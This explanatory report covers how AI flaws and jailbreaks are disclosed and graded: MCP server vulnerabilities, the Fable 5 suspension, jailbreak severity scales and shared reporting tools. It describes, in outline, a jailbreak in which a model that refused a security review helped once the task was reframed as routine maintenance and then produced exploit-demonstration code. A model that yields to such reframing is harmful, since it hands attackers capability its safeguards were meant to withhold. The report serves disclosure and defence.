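Alt Security, a cybersecurity firm, had mixed results when it reported flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI assistants to other programs. With MCP, an assistant can, for example, open files or look up a customer's order. A company that wants assistants to use its service sets up an "MCP server" to handle their requests. Anthropic introduced the standard in November 2024 and gave it to a foundation within the Linux Foundation in December 2025.

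Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, describes five flaws that Alt Security has made public:

- One in an MCP server from Amazon Web Services (AWS) let the researchers get past some authentication checks and carry out unauthorised operations in a test account.
- Three in a tool that helps assistants work with software repositories could expose secret source code and login details, depending on how a company had set it up.
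- One in Ruflo, an open-source AI platform, could expose private networks under certain settings.

Alt Security said that fixes were available for all five of its public findings. AWS handled its flaw well. On 27 October it confirmed the problem in a security bulletin, told customers to upgrade, and thanked Yuval Elbar, who had reported it. The case closely resembles the curl one, because the flaw was in a specific piece of software that its owner could fix.

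But the firm had also privately reported dozens of other flaws, many of which were still unpatched in late November. How bad that is depends on when it sent the reports, because a two-week wait for a patch is normal but a six-month wait is not.

Anthropic can't fix these flaws itself, because each server's maker has to write a fix and each customer then has to install it. Noa Hen, who co-founded Alt Security, said the flaws came mainly from how developers had used the protocol rather than the protocol itself, and that no single company was to blame. The foundation could publish safer examples for developers to copy, but that wouldn't repair the servers already in use.

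Finding the flaws was much quicker than fixing them will be. After some initial manual work, the team sped up its search with an AI tool, and Elbar said this took three days. Hen said that businesses now hear about more vulnerabilities than they can fix. A small team that receives a dozen valid reports in one week may need months to deal with them, even if it answers every email. Unlike xAI's silence, this problem wouldn't go away if companies opened more reporting channels.

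### Why the public cases are a biased sample

The public record of ordinary security flaws tends to make companies look better than they are, because finders who follow coordinated disclosure normally wait for a fix before they publish. This keeps the slowest cases out of public view. All five of the public flaws in Alt Security's results have fixes, for example, so someone who saw only those would think the companies had a perfect record.

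Public accounts of jailbreak reports probably have the opposite bias, toward cases where the company responded badly. Finders who get a polite reply and a quick fix have little to write about, and those who reported through a biology bounty may need permission to write anything. Finders whom the company ignored have much more to write about and may not have signed an agreement. Barton-Cooper's experience with xAI became public because he was writing an article about why jailbreak reporting is broken.

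Counting public accounts is a poor way to estimate a company's reliability, because researchers whose reports were ignored may be more likely to write about what happened. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer receives 200 jailbreak reports in a year, handles 180 of them well and ignores 20. If three of the satisfied finders and ten of the ignored ones publish accounts, 77% of those 13 accounts will be complaints, although the developer's actual failure rate is 10%.

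Figures from the broker 0DIN give some idea of how many jailbreaks stop working without publicity. 0DIN tries its catalogue of jailbreaks on new models, and its *one jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. SecurityWeek also notes that many ChatGPT jailbreaks have stopped working over the years, while researchers keep finding new ones.

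The drop in 0DIN's figures is encouraging, but it probably overstates the progress. The suspension of Fable 5 cut the last test short, and 0DIN expects the figure of 11 to rise. A catalogue also consists of methods found on earlier models, so a new model could resist most of them and still be vulnerable to methods nobody has tried yet. The totals also don't show why the jailbreaks failed. Anthropic may have fixed some in response to reports, but better training or stricter classifiers could have stopped others that nobody had reported.

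Better evidence would have to start with every report a company received, including those it rejected. The company could publish how many reports a person answered, how many its staff reproduced, and how long fixes took. Google has released a few such numbers for its AI bounty, but that programme excluded jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the time to fix made public for each model.

A survey of finders could cover what the company's figures leave out, such as whether the replies were useful and whether the fix held on retesting. It would need to sample from everyone who had submitted a report, because people recruited on social media would mostly be the angry ones. A bounty platform such as HackerOne could do this fairly easily for the programmes it runs, since it already has the submitters' contact details. But its survey would miss people like Barton-Cooper, who sent his report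 to an ordinary email address.

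## Grading severity: the Fable 5 suspension and the scales that followed

In June 2026 a US government order took Anthropic's two newest models offline three days after their release, because of a report about a single jailbreak. Officials, Anthropic and an outside expert who had read the report disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was, and had no common scale for comparing their judgements. Anthropic proposed one soon afterwards, and an industry body proposed another in November.

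### From release to return

The order covered Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use, and Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted version for vetted security partners.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern time | Anthropic receives an export control directive |
| 12 June, 9:59 pm | Fable 5 stops answering |
| 15 June | Dozens of security experts sign an open letter against the controls |
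| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 |

Willison timed the cut-off with a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute until the request returned an error. He also reproduces the statement Anthropic issued that evening. The directive barred foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using either model. This included Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company complied by blocking access for everyone. Anthropic wrote that the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

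*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the organisations approved on 26 June run or defend critical infrastructure. According to CyberScoop, the remaining restrictions ended after Anthropic agreed with the Commerce Department to add new safeguards. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a "fragile truce".

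### How the Amazon report reached the government

The report came from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing. According to a podcast summarised in The Executive Brief's *Trump export control order forced Anthropic to disband Mythos derivative Fable 5*, Anthropic had asked Amazon to review the models before their release. If so, Amazon began testing at Anthropic's invitation and knew whom to tell about what it found.

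Anthropic had seen the report by the evening of 12 June, according to its statement. It is less clear how officials got it. Anthropic writes only that the government "became aware of" it. The headline of Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* suggests that the warning came from Amazon itself, while The Atlantic, in a passage Willison quotes, calls the document the White House's report. The accounts are consistent with Amazon giving its findings to officials, but they don't establish who passed them on, or when.

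Amazon and Anthropic had an agreed way to share such findings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which both belong. Amazon joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications* page, and *FMF Information Sharing* dates the members' sharing agreement to March 2025. None of the accounts of the suspension mentions that agreement, an embargo or a coordinator such as CERT/CC. There is no evidence that anyone used the agreement, but exchanges between members may be confidential, so this doesn't prove that Amazon bypassed it.

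It's also impossible to tell how long Anthropic had to respond. If Amazon finished its report after the launch, Anthropic had at most three days. If Amazon finished during the pre-release review, Anthropic may have known about the problem for weeks and decided it was minor.

Telling a government about a jailbreak isn't improper in itself, since officials may need to protect people while a company works on a fix. But officials need a way to judge such reports, and in June there was no accepted one.

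Anthropic has since promised to notify the government when someone identifies a significant jailbreak, and to share the new safeguards so officials can test them. It will also take part in a federal vulnerability clearinghouse set up under a 2 June executive order. A researcher who reports a serious jailbreak to Anthropic can now expect the company to tell officials.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

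Katie Moussouris, a bug bounty pioneer who runs the disclosure firm Luta Security, appears to have been the only outside expert to read the report before the controls ended. She describes it in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped when the researchers presented the job as routine maintenance. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

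Anthropic describes the result differently, saying that Fable 5 identified a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one. Both accounts could describe the same output, since an obvious way to test a repair is to try the attack and see whether it fails. Much of the disagreement comes from this overlap between testing a repair and demonstrating an attack.

The government has said the least about its reasoning. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that he hoped Anthropic would fix "the safety issue" and that Fable would then return. Officials and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed about the jailbreak's severity, according to The Executive Brief's *White House and Anthropic pivot from export controls to AI security benchmarks*, which cites POLITICO.

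There is a reasonable case for caution, whether or not officials had it in mind. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled people, at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If rewording a request gets past the safeguards for easy flaws, it might also work for difficult ones. Checking that takes time, and millions of people could use Fable 5 in the meantime.

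Anthropic answered that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. Less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tested, including the small and fairly old Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic classed the jailbreak as minor, meaning that it only unlocks requests that the company's classifiers block as a precaution. Its other categories are narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks.

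The comparison is convincing about what the Amazon researchers demonstrated, but less so about what someone else could do with the technique. Flaws that are already public, or that a researcher has planted for a test, may be much easier to find than an unknown flaw in well-tested software. A weak model succeeded on easy examples, but the same wording might still unlock Fable 5's full ability on hard ones. A better test would try the technique on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find.

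Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that there had been a bypass. In her view, the model was helping with the work defenders have to do, which is to find a flaw, repair it and confirm that the repair works. She argued that nobody could meaningfully "fix" the behaviour without making the model worse at defence. She also had relevant experience of export controls. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on such controls, added rules on "intrusion software" so broad that they covered vulnerability disclosure, and she spent years helping to negotiate exemptions.

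Moussouris's assessment is the best independent evidence available, though Anthropic chose her as a reader. According to The Atlantic, she said Anthropic wasn't paying her. Her prediction about the fix was half right. Anthropic's new classifier interfered with ordinary coding, as she expected, but it did stop the behaviour. In a July post titled "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders", she argued that the suspension had inconvenienced Chinese developers without slowing them down.

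The experts' open letter is weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because Moussouris says her colleagues hadn't read the report. They could still judge the model, and CyberScoop quotes their view that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good". That view supports lifting the controls, but it is somewhat at odds with Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5.

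### A separate claim by Pliny

Some early coverage described a much broader jailbreak than the one in the Amazon report, which, as Anthropic and Moussouris describe it, concerned only software. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Commerce directive*, citing Axios, says officials were worried about reports of a method that got around safeguards on cybersecurity, chemistry and biology.

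The broader description sounds more like Pliny the Liberator's claim to have "liberated" Fable 5. That claim, which Anthropic disputed, covered chemistry as well as cybersecurity. But the Executive Brief's account doesn't mention Pliny, and Anthropic traces the order to the Amazon report.

Officials may have heard about both and treated them as one problem. Anyone studying the episode should keep them separate, because combining them would misrepresent a narrow finding about code as a universal jailbreak. When the controls ended, Anthropic said nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

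### Did severity decide the outcome?

Some people doubted that the jailbreak's severity was the real reason for the order. Senator Mark Warner asked whether "objective national security concerns" were behind the decision, according to CyberScoop, and pointed to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic and its willingness to weaken other export controls. Axios, in an article Willison discusses, reported that personality clashes had played a part. One unnamed source said the solution might be a change of attitude, after which "everyone feels safe, secure and happy".

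The UK AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol, a more serious kind of finding than the one in the Amazon report, yet the White House cleared the model for wide release a week after Fable 5 returned. OpenAI had already accepted a limited launch and worked on fixes, so officials may have had more confidence in the process. The different treatment doesn't prove favouritism, but it makes it hard to believe that severity alone explains what happened to Fable 5.

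The case shows that one disputed report can lead to every customer losing access to a model, but not how likely that is to happen again or whether the government would treat another company the same way. It could discourage outside testing, since a developer that saw what Amazon's review led to might hesitate to invite a partner to review its next model. But it could also encourage testing, as Anthropic responded by opening its cyber jailbreak programme.

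### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The levels are CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

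A grader scores the jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | What the grader asks | Scores low | Scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other available tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a big saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many different targets and tasks |
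| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker get hold of the technique? | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted finder is keeping it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns expertise in prompting models. A jailbreak that gave a professional attacker excellent help but took a fortnight of careful prompting to reproduce would score high on capability gain and low on ease.

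If the capability gain is zero, the grader stops there and the result is CJS-0. Otherwise, the grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Anthropic can't lower that level but may raise it, for example if it can't block the jailbreak soon or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with other unresolved findings.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. It was in Log4j, a free logging component used by a huge number of programs, and it let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell at the time, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been very large. Even if the technique worked for nothing else, and so scored zero for breadth, Anthropic could still raise the final level, possibly to CJS-4, because its rules allow this for critical, hard-to-find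 flaws in widely used software.

If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the jailbreak is CJS-0, even though the model has done the same thing as in the first case. Every security scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero.

This makes sense if the purpose is to measure what the jailbreak adds. Some servers may still run the old version of Log4j, and an attack on one could be devastating, but an attacker doesn't need a jailbroken model to carry it out.

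On Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak in the Amazon report would also be CJS-0, since the other models it tested could do the same. That would mean the government had suspended two models over a finding in the lowest category. This grade deserves some suspicion, because Anthropic drafted the scale just after arguing that this jailbreak was minor, and the rule that stops the grading at zero reflects its main argument. An official who thought the technique would work on harder flaws would score the capability gain above zero, and the scale provides no way to resolve that disagreement.

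### The Frontier Model Forum's proposal

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own system for rating AI jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores the severity of software flaws out of ten. The article's headline lists the criteria as capability gains, scope and ease of deployment.

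These closely match three of Anthropic's four criteria. The headline doesn't mention the fourth, discoverability, though a headline could easily leave a criterion out. The resemblance is unsurprising because Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all belong to the Forum.

The clearest difference from Anthropic's draft is who is behind it. Anthropic wrote its draft with partners soon after its models had been suspended. The Forum also includes OpenAI and Meta, so a scale its members accepted would apply to more of the models people use. It would also be harder to dismiss as one company's defence of its own product, though developers would still have written it. Before relying on it, a finder should check whether it covers biology, who assigns the score and whether she can challenge it.

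Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that if jailbreaks will never go away completely, organisations need a standard way to decide which ones to deal with first. AI companies are trying to do in months what took software security two decades. However, Spring and colleagues found that CVSS, software's own severity scale, didn't suit a general weakness in machine learning.

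### Who does the grading, and would two graders agree?

Anthropic grades the reports it receives, so a published scale doesn't remove the conflict of interest that Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to. The rule against lowering a provisional level gives the finder only weak protection, because the company also chooses the four scores that produce that level.

The scale does make it easier to dispute a severity grade. A finder who thinks her jailbreak is serious can ask for the four scores instead of just repeating her claim. If Anthropic gave her a zero for breadth because it thought the technique worked on only one vulnerability, she can send two more examples. The independent appeal that Barton-Cooper and Gleave want would also be more practical if the judge had only one or two scores to examine.

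Graders who disagree slightly about capability gain could still assign very different severity levels. For example, two graders might agree that a jailbreak is already public, works on many targets and succeeds on the first try. If one thinks it offers slightly more than existing tools, all those high marks count toward the total, but if the other thinks it offers nothing extra, none of them count and the result is CJS-0. The Amazon report shows that such disagreements are likely, because a grader has to decide whether to score what the finder demonstrated or what the technique might do elsewhere.

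The Forum's members could easily measure how often graders agree, much as Piao and colleagues checked their labelling of vendors' policies. Members could give the same 20 old jailbreaks to graders at several companies and to some outsiders, then publish the results without describing the jailbreaks. Until someone does this, a CJS level is better treated as one company's opinion in a standard format.

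The discoverability criterion may also reward finders for making jailbreaks public. Public jailbreaks rightly score higher because they pose a more immediate danger. But if a company deals with the highest levels first, someone who reports a jailbreak privately will wait longer than someone who posts the same one on X. A company could avoid this by ignoring discoverability when it sets the deadline for a fix, and using it only to decide on emergency measures.

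### Does a moving baseline understate the harm?

Because a jailbreak's severity is graded against the tools already available, its score can fall even if nobody fixes it. Moussouris expected many foreign and openly downloadable models to match Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within months. If she was right, a jailbreak that scored high for capability gain in June could score zero by the end of the year, and a developer that had delayed fixing it might no longer need to.

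The problem is worse for transferable flaws. Suppose one jailbreak gets models from five developers to write the same dangerous exploit. If each developer counts the other four jailbroken models as existing tools, each can conclude that its own model adds nothing, so none has a reason to hurry, even though the exploit is available from all five.

One developer's weak safeguards could also lower the severity scores of jailbreaks in other developers' models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from Gleave's organisation FAR.AI, reports tests of how much it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. If a grader treats any help an attacker can get from Grok for $300 as already available,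 a Fable 5 jailbreak that provides the same help will look harmless.

By contrast, the broker 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a scoring system in which a jailbreak is more severe the more models and vendors it affects. An exploit that works on five developers' models would score higher on this measure than one that works on a single model.

Anthropic's scale measures whether blocking the jailbreak in one model would hinder attackers, which a company needs to know when deciding what its engineers should work on. 0DIN's comes closer to measuring how much harm the jailbreak could do across the industry, which should matter more to a coordinator or a government. Anthropic's scale would handle shared flaws better if graders compared a jailbreak only with what attackers could still do after every developer had blocked it.

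### Biology and other subjects

Anthropic's scale covers only cybersecurity, so a universal biology jailbreak has no CJS level. The company's biology bounty uses an internal rubric that participants can't see. 0DIN's system is meant to work across topics, so a scale doesn't have to be limited to one field.

The CJS scale would need substantial changes to cover biology. A grader can check an exploit by running it against a test copy of the program, but nobody can safely check instructions for a pathogen by following them. Comparing models would also mean asking several of them for the most dangerous answers they can give and having someone judge which answers would work. The highest capability scores on the CJS scale go to jailbreaks that help experts, but a biology scale would also have to give proper weight to a model that guides a beginner through work she couldn't otherwise do.

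The scale also does not cover flaws that involve no attacker. If a chatbot gave some patients worse advice than others, a grader using these criteria would have nothing to score, because no one would have gained a capability.

### Whether developers use the scales

Anthropic has made the clearest commitment to using its severity scale. It proposes to base its response to each new jailbreak on its severity, and says it will start putting temporary protections in place as soon as it confirms one of the most severe, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. It also planned to have a team watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

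That example is too extreme to show much about ordinary decisions. Anthropic's announcement doesn't set a deadline for fixing a CJS-3 or explain what happens to a CJS-1, so outsiders can't yet tell whether reports rated at higher levels get faster responses. Quartz describes Amazon, Microsoft and Google as collaborators on the framework, but helping to draft a scale doesn't commit them to using it for reports about their own models.

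The scale could be especially useful for deciding when to involve the government. Anthropic promises to tell officials about "significant" jailbreaks but doesn't link that word to a level on the scale. If it set the threshold at CJS-3, for example, a finder could estimate before reporting a jailbreak whether officials would hear about it, and officials would know roughly what kind of problem to expect.

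## Shared reporting systems and researchers' own disclosure rules

Someone whose finding affects five AI companies has to deal with five sets of rules. Researchers have tried to avoid this by building shared systems that send one report to everyone affected. Some have also published their own rules on how long they will wait before making a finding public.

### The 2025 proposal

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors, sets out a process for reporting AI flaws. Longpre and Appel summarise its three parts as a standard flaw report, disclosure programmes with a broad scope, and a coordination centre.

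Each flaw report would record which system failed and when, how to reproduce the failure, which of the developer's policies it breaks, and tags to help staff decide what to fix first. Developers would accept reports of safety and trustworthiness flaws as well as security ones, allow anonymous reporting, and stay in touch with reporters during the repair. They would also promise not to take legal action without evidence that a researcher had broken the testing rules. This is a little more generous than the 2024 safe harbour proposal, which would have required researchers to justify their conduct in a dispute.

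The Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone who could help fix the flaw, including data suppliers, model developers, hosting services and app makers. It would tell the public later. For sensitive flaws, it would set the publication date and handle requests for more time, so neither the finder nor the developer would control the date alone.

The co-authors came from 24 organisations, including Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which sell the kind of reporting platform the proposal recommends, also took part. Co-authoring the proposal doesn't commit a person's employer to anything, so the list shows interest in the idea more than agreement to adopt it.

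The organisers of a testing event at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024 had already tried part of the process. They used an independent panel, as Cattell and colleagues had proposed, to settle disputes between finders and developers. Participants received a description of what the model was supposed to do and had to submit statistical evidence that it had failed. The event showed that this can work when everyone has agreed to take part, but that agreement is hard to get elsewhere.

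### An audit of 12 reporting systems

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems before building their own. Four belong to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The others include coordinators such as CERT/CC and CISA, several databases of AI failures, the broker 0DIN, and a reporting framework from the OECD. The researchers recorded what each system accepts, the questions on its form, and what happens to a report after it is submitted. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations.

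They found five problems and designed part of FLARE-AI, a free, open-source reporting tool, around each.

| Problem | What the audit found | FLARE-AI's response |
|---|---|---|
| Channels are hard to find | Many AI researchers didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, and even fewer knew about the coordinators | A page listing 15 reporting systems and when to use each |
| Scope is unclear and categories clash | Google defines four kinds of prompt attack but accepts three in its bounty | Accepts any flaw and sorts it with a few questions |
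| Forms ask for different things | Forms have between 7 and 53 fields, and most ask only for the model's name | Six required fields and up to 30 in all, shown when relevant |
| Reports stay with whoever receives them | There is little evidence that developers share reports with competitors | One machine-readable report for several recipients |
| Some evidence is illegal to possess | Only one system gives guidance on child sexual abuse material | Asks about this at the start and directs people to the authorities |

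The third problem affects how quickly a developer can reproduce a flaw. Developers told the researchers that they need to know how the finder accessed the model. Claude, for example, is available through its website, the API and other companies' products. Developers also want to know whether the finder has disclosed the flaw publicly or is about to, but only CERT/CC's and Google's forms include that question.

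Three of the 12 systems accept anonymous reports, nine offer a route to publication, and eight have some process for sharing reports or coordinating with others. The last figure counts systems that have such a process, whether or not anyone uses it. It includes forms from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, although the paper found little sign that developers tell each other about flaws.

The audit is also slightly out of date. The researchers looked at Anthropic's form in July 2025 and OpenAI's security form that September, before OpenAI's public safety bounty and Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme existed. The comparison also omits both companies' biology bounties. The nine systems that allow publication therefore offer little assurance that someone who finds a jailbreak can publish it.

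### One report, from the form to CERT/CC

The researcher with a biology jailbreak that works on five developers' models could use FLARE-AI to avoid writing five reports. The form's first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. She would answer no, yes and no, which would make her finding a vulnerability. If someone had already used the jailbreak to hurt people, it would be a security incident instead.

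She then names the affected models and can give her contact details. The form shows the usage policies of the products she has selected, so she can say which rule the models broke. She rates the severity for individuals and for society separately, because a problem that looks minor in one conversation can be serious across millions. She can also add failure rates, files and her publication plans.

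The fields the paper lists don't include her access tier or any notice that another model had answered, so she should put them in the description. She also has to decide how much of a dangerous answer to attach, because a file describing how to make a weapon could do harm if it reached the wrong recipient, and the form's checks on sensitive content focus on child abuse material.

At the last step she downloads the report and chooses its recipients. FLARE-AI selects likely ones for her based on the models and type of flaw. If she includes CERT/CC, the report goes to VINCE, CERT/CC's system for coordinating vulnerability cases. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC's staff and the university's AI security response team review the report. If they think it warrants action, they arrange disclosure with the affected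 companies and can issue a CVE number and a public notice.

VINCE gives the finder, the companies and CERT/CC a shared space for each case. According to CERT/CC, this is faster than having a coordinator relay every message. The finder can report without a VINCE account but needs one to participate actively in the discussion.

This would help her. For example, CERT/CC could reach Google's security staff when she couldn't send her method through the feedback button in Google's products. But she would earn nothing, and she might still lose the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties by reporting this way first.

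### Who receives the reports now

FLARE-AI can currently deliver reports to far fewer recipients than the dozens of options described in the paper. In their launch post of 1 July 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) wrote that the demonstration version delivered reports only to "a few organizations" that had agreed to accept them. For all others, the tool produced a list of suggested recipients and a file that the finder had to send herself.

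The launch post doesn't list those few organisations. Carnegie Mellon University identifies VINCE as one of the connected routes, so CERT/CC is the only publicly confirmed recipient. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design, and a Google employee co-authored the paper, but none of the three companies has said it accepts FLARE-AI reports.

There are no public figures on how many people have used the tool since July, or on whether any report led to a fix. The evidence that it works comes from sessions in which security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had found earlier. The researchers pointed out confusing terms and missing options, which the team corrected. The sessions helped improve the form, but they don't show that more people will report flaws or that companies will fix them faster.

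A finder who wants the US government to act also needs to report separately through CISA's own system. According to CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon*, CISA planned to open that system in September 2026 and require everyone to use it for CISA reports after 17 November. Reports sent through the older VINCE still reach CERT/CC, but a report that FLARE-AI delivers there may not get CISA to open a case.

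### The proposed clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave call FLARE-AI "a concrete first step" towards the independent clearinghouse they want for jailbreaks. FLARE-AI forwards reports to other organisations and leaves the decisions to them, but the clearinghouse would make some of those decisions itself.

The clearinghouse would take reports all year, after checking each finder's identity. Its staff would grade every jailbreak against the same criteria, and outside specialists would judge whether the model's answers were dangerous. Staff would tell all affected developers and the relevant governments at the same time, under a time-limited embargo. Developers could also use the clearinghouse to share examples for training their classifiers. Afterwards, the finder would get public credit and a developer-funded bounty, and the clearinghouse would publish how many jailbreaks each model had,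 how severe they were and how long they took to fix.

For the researcher with the five-model jailbreak, the bounty may matter most, because she could warn all five companies and still be paid.

Everyone else would benefit most from a clearinghouse's statistics. Unlike the accounts that finders choose to publish, its records would include the reports that companies handled well.

The plan's identity checks would discourage pseudonymous jailbreakers such as Pliny, who may be among the people most likely to publish a working method. FLARE-AI instead allows anonymous reports, which protects finders but makes it harder to ask them follow-up questions. Developers would fund the clearinghouse's rewards and help write its grading criteria, so it would need protection from the companies it was grading. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say who would employ its staff.

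The US government also has a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, for software vulnerabilities. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought officials had promised too much for the programme, but expected it to help organisations decide what to patch first. A jailbreak clearinghouse would have a harder job because it would have to coordinate responses to flaws that often have no patch.

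### AEF-1 and Transluce's 60-day limit

Finders can set their own disclosure terms without waiting for new institutions. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of organisations that test AI systems, published the AEF-1 standard, which requires evaluators, among other things, to publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they find. The forum's founding members include METR, RAND and Transluce, and the European AI Office has endorsed the standard's key provisions, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026).

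Transluce, a non-profit that founded and chairs the forum, published such a policy in August 2026. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* treats security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws differently.

Transluce's disclosure policy defines a security vulnerability as a reproducible fault that people widely agree is undesirable, that could give attackers meaningful help soon, and that has a feasible technical fix. This covers ordinary security holes and a few of the worst safeguard failures, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce will generally tell the developer first and publish within 60 days if the system is publicly available. It may agree to wait longer if the developer is trying in good faith to fix the problem. If other companies' models probably have the same flaw, Transluce may tell those companies as well.

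Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing behavioural flaws, such as flattery that misleads users, manipulation, hate speech and bad responses to people in a mental health crisis. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help the public. For example, if a chatbot handles suicidal users badly, warning the public early could help people choose a safer product and would give an attacker almost nothing.

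This distinction is sensible and deals with a problem that software disclosure rules mostly don't cover. An embargo protects users while someone prepares a fix, but if nobody is preparing one or knows how to, it mainly protects the company.

The requirement for a feasible fix could be hard to apply to jailbreaks, however, because Google has said that fully mitigating them may be infeasible. A strict reading would then exclude universal jailbreaks from the security category, even though the policy gives them as an example of it. The sensible reading is that blocking one particular method counts as a fix. A developer that wants advance notice would have good reason to accept this reading, since claiming that no fix is possible would weaken its case for receiving notice.

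Sixty days is shorter than the usual 90 but slightly longer than the 50 days that most companies got in CERT/CC's notice about two widespread jailbreaks. It's also twice the 30 days that, from 2027, Anthropic will give other companies for serious software bugs, so developers can't easily call it unreasonable.

Transluce's disclosure rules allow it to give no advance notice to a developer that has no reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbour, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. The rules don't specify what the safe harbour must cover. If a company protected people who look for data leaks but not those who test for jailbreaks, Transluce would have to decide whether that was enough.

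Using this option could hurt both users and the developer, because a company can't prepare a defence against a flaw it hasn't heard about. Transluce can still withhold the details if publishing them would do more harm than good, as it would with a recipe for a chemical weapon. The option is probably most useful if it persuades companies to adopt safe harbour before anyone has to exercise it.

Transluce acknowledges that it may be unable to follow its normal disclosure rules if it signs a non-disclosure agreement to get privileged access. In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum tried to improve the terms of such access with an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. The letter asked companies that let evaluators work inside them to give evaluators full control over what they write, and to help them be open about their methods, findings and access.

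Evaluators may also go easy on a company because of job ties or hopes of future access. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that the standard can't stop a company from using future access as leverage. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back might agree too readily to a longer embargo. Publishing a 60-day limit doesn't remove that temptation, but outsiders can then hold the evaluator to the limit.

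AEF-1 also does little to help freelancers. It was written for evaluation organisations, and *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that it fits some kinds of evaluation project imperfectly. A freelancer could copy Transluce's policy, but a company is less likely to take her deadline seriously, and she has no institution to support her if the company threatens to sue.

### What if developers ignore the reports?

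None of these systems can require a developer to fix anything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave concede that FLARE-AI depends on developers choosing to take part. CERT/CC's experience with the two widespread jailbreaks is discouraging, since it recorded a statement from only one of the seven companies it contacted.

A shared system can still make it harder for companies to ignore a report. If a finder emails one company, that company may be the only other party that knows about the flaw, but if CERT/CC also has the report, it can publish a notice and name the companies that didn't respond. Transluce's limit has a similar effect, because the developer knows that waiting won't keep the finding private. The clearinghouse would go further by publishing each model's repair times, which customers and regulators could compare.

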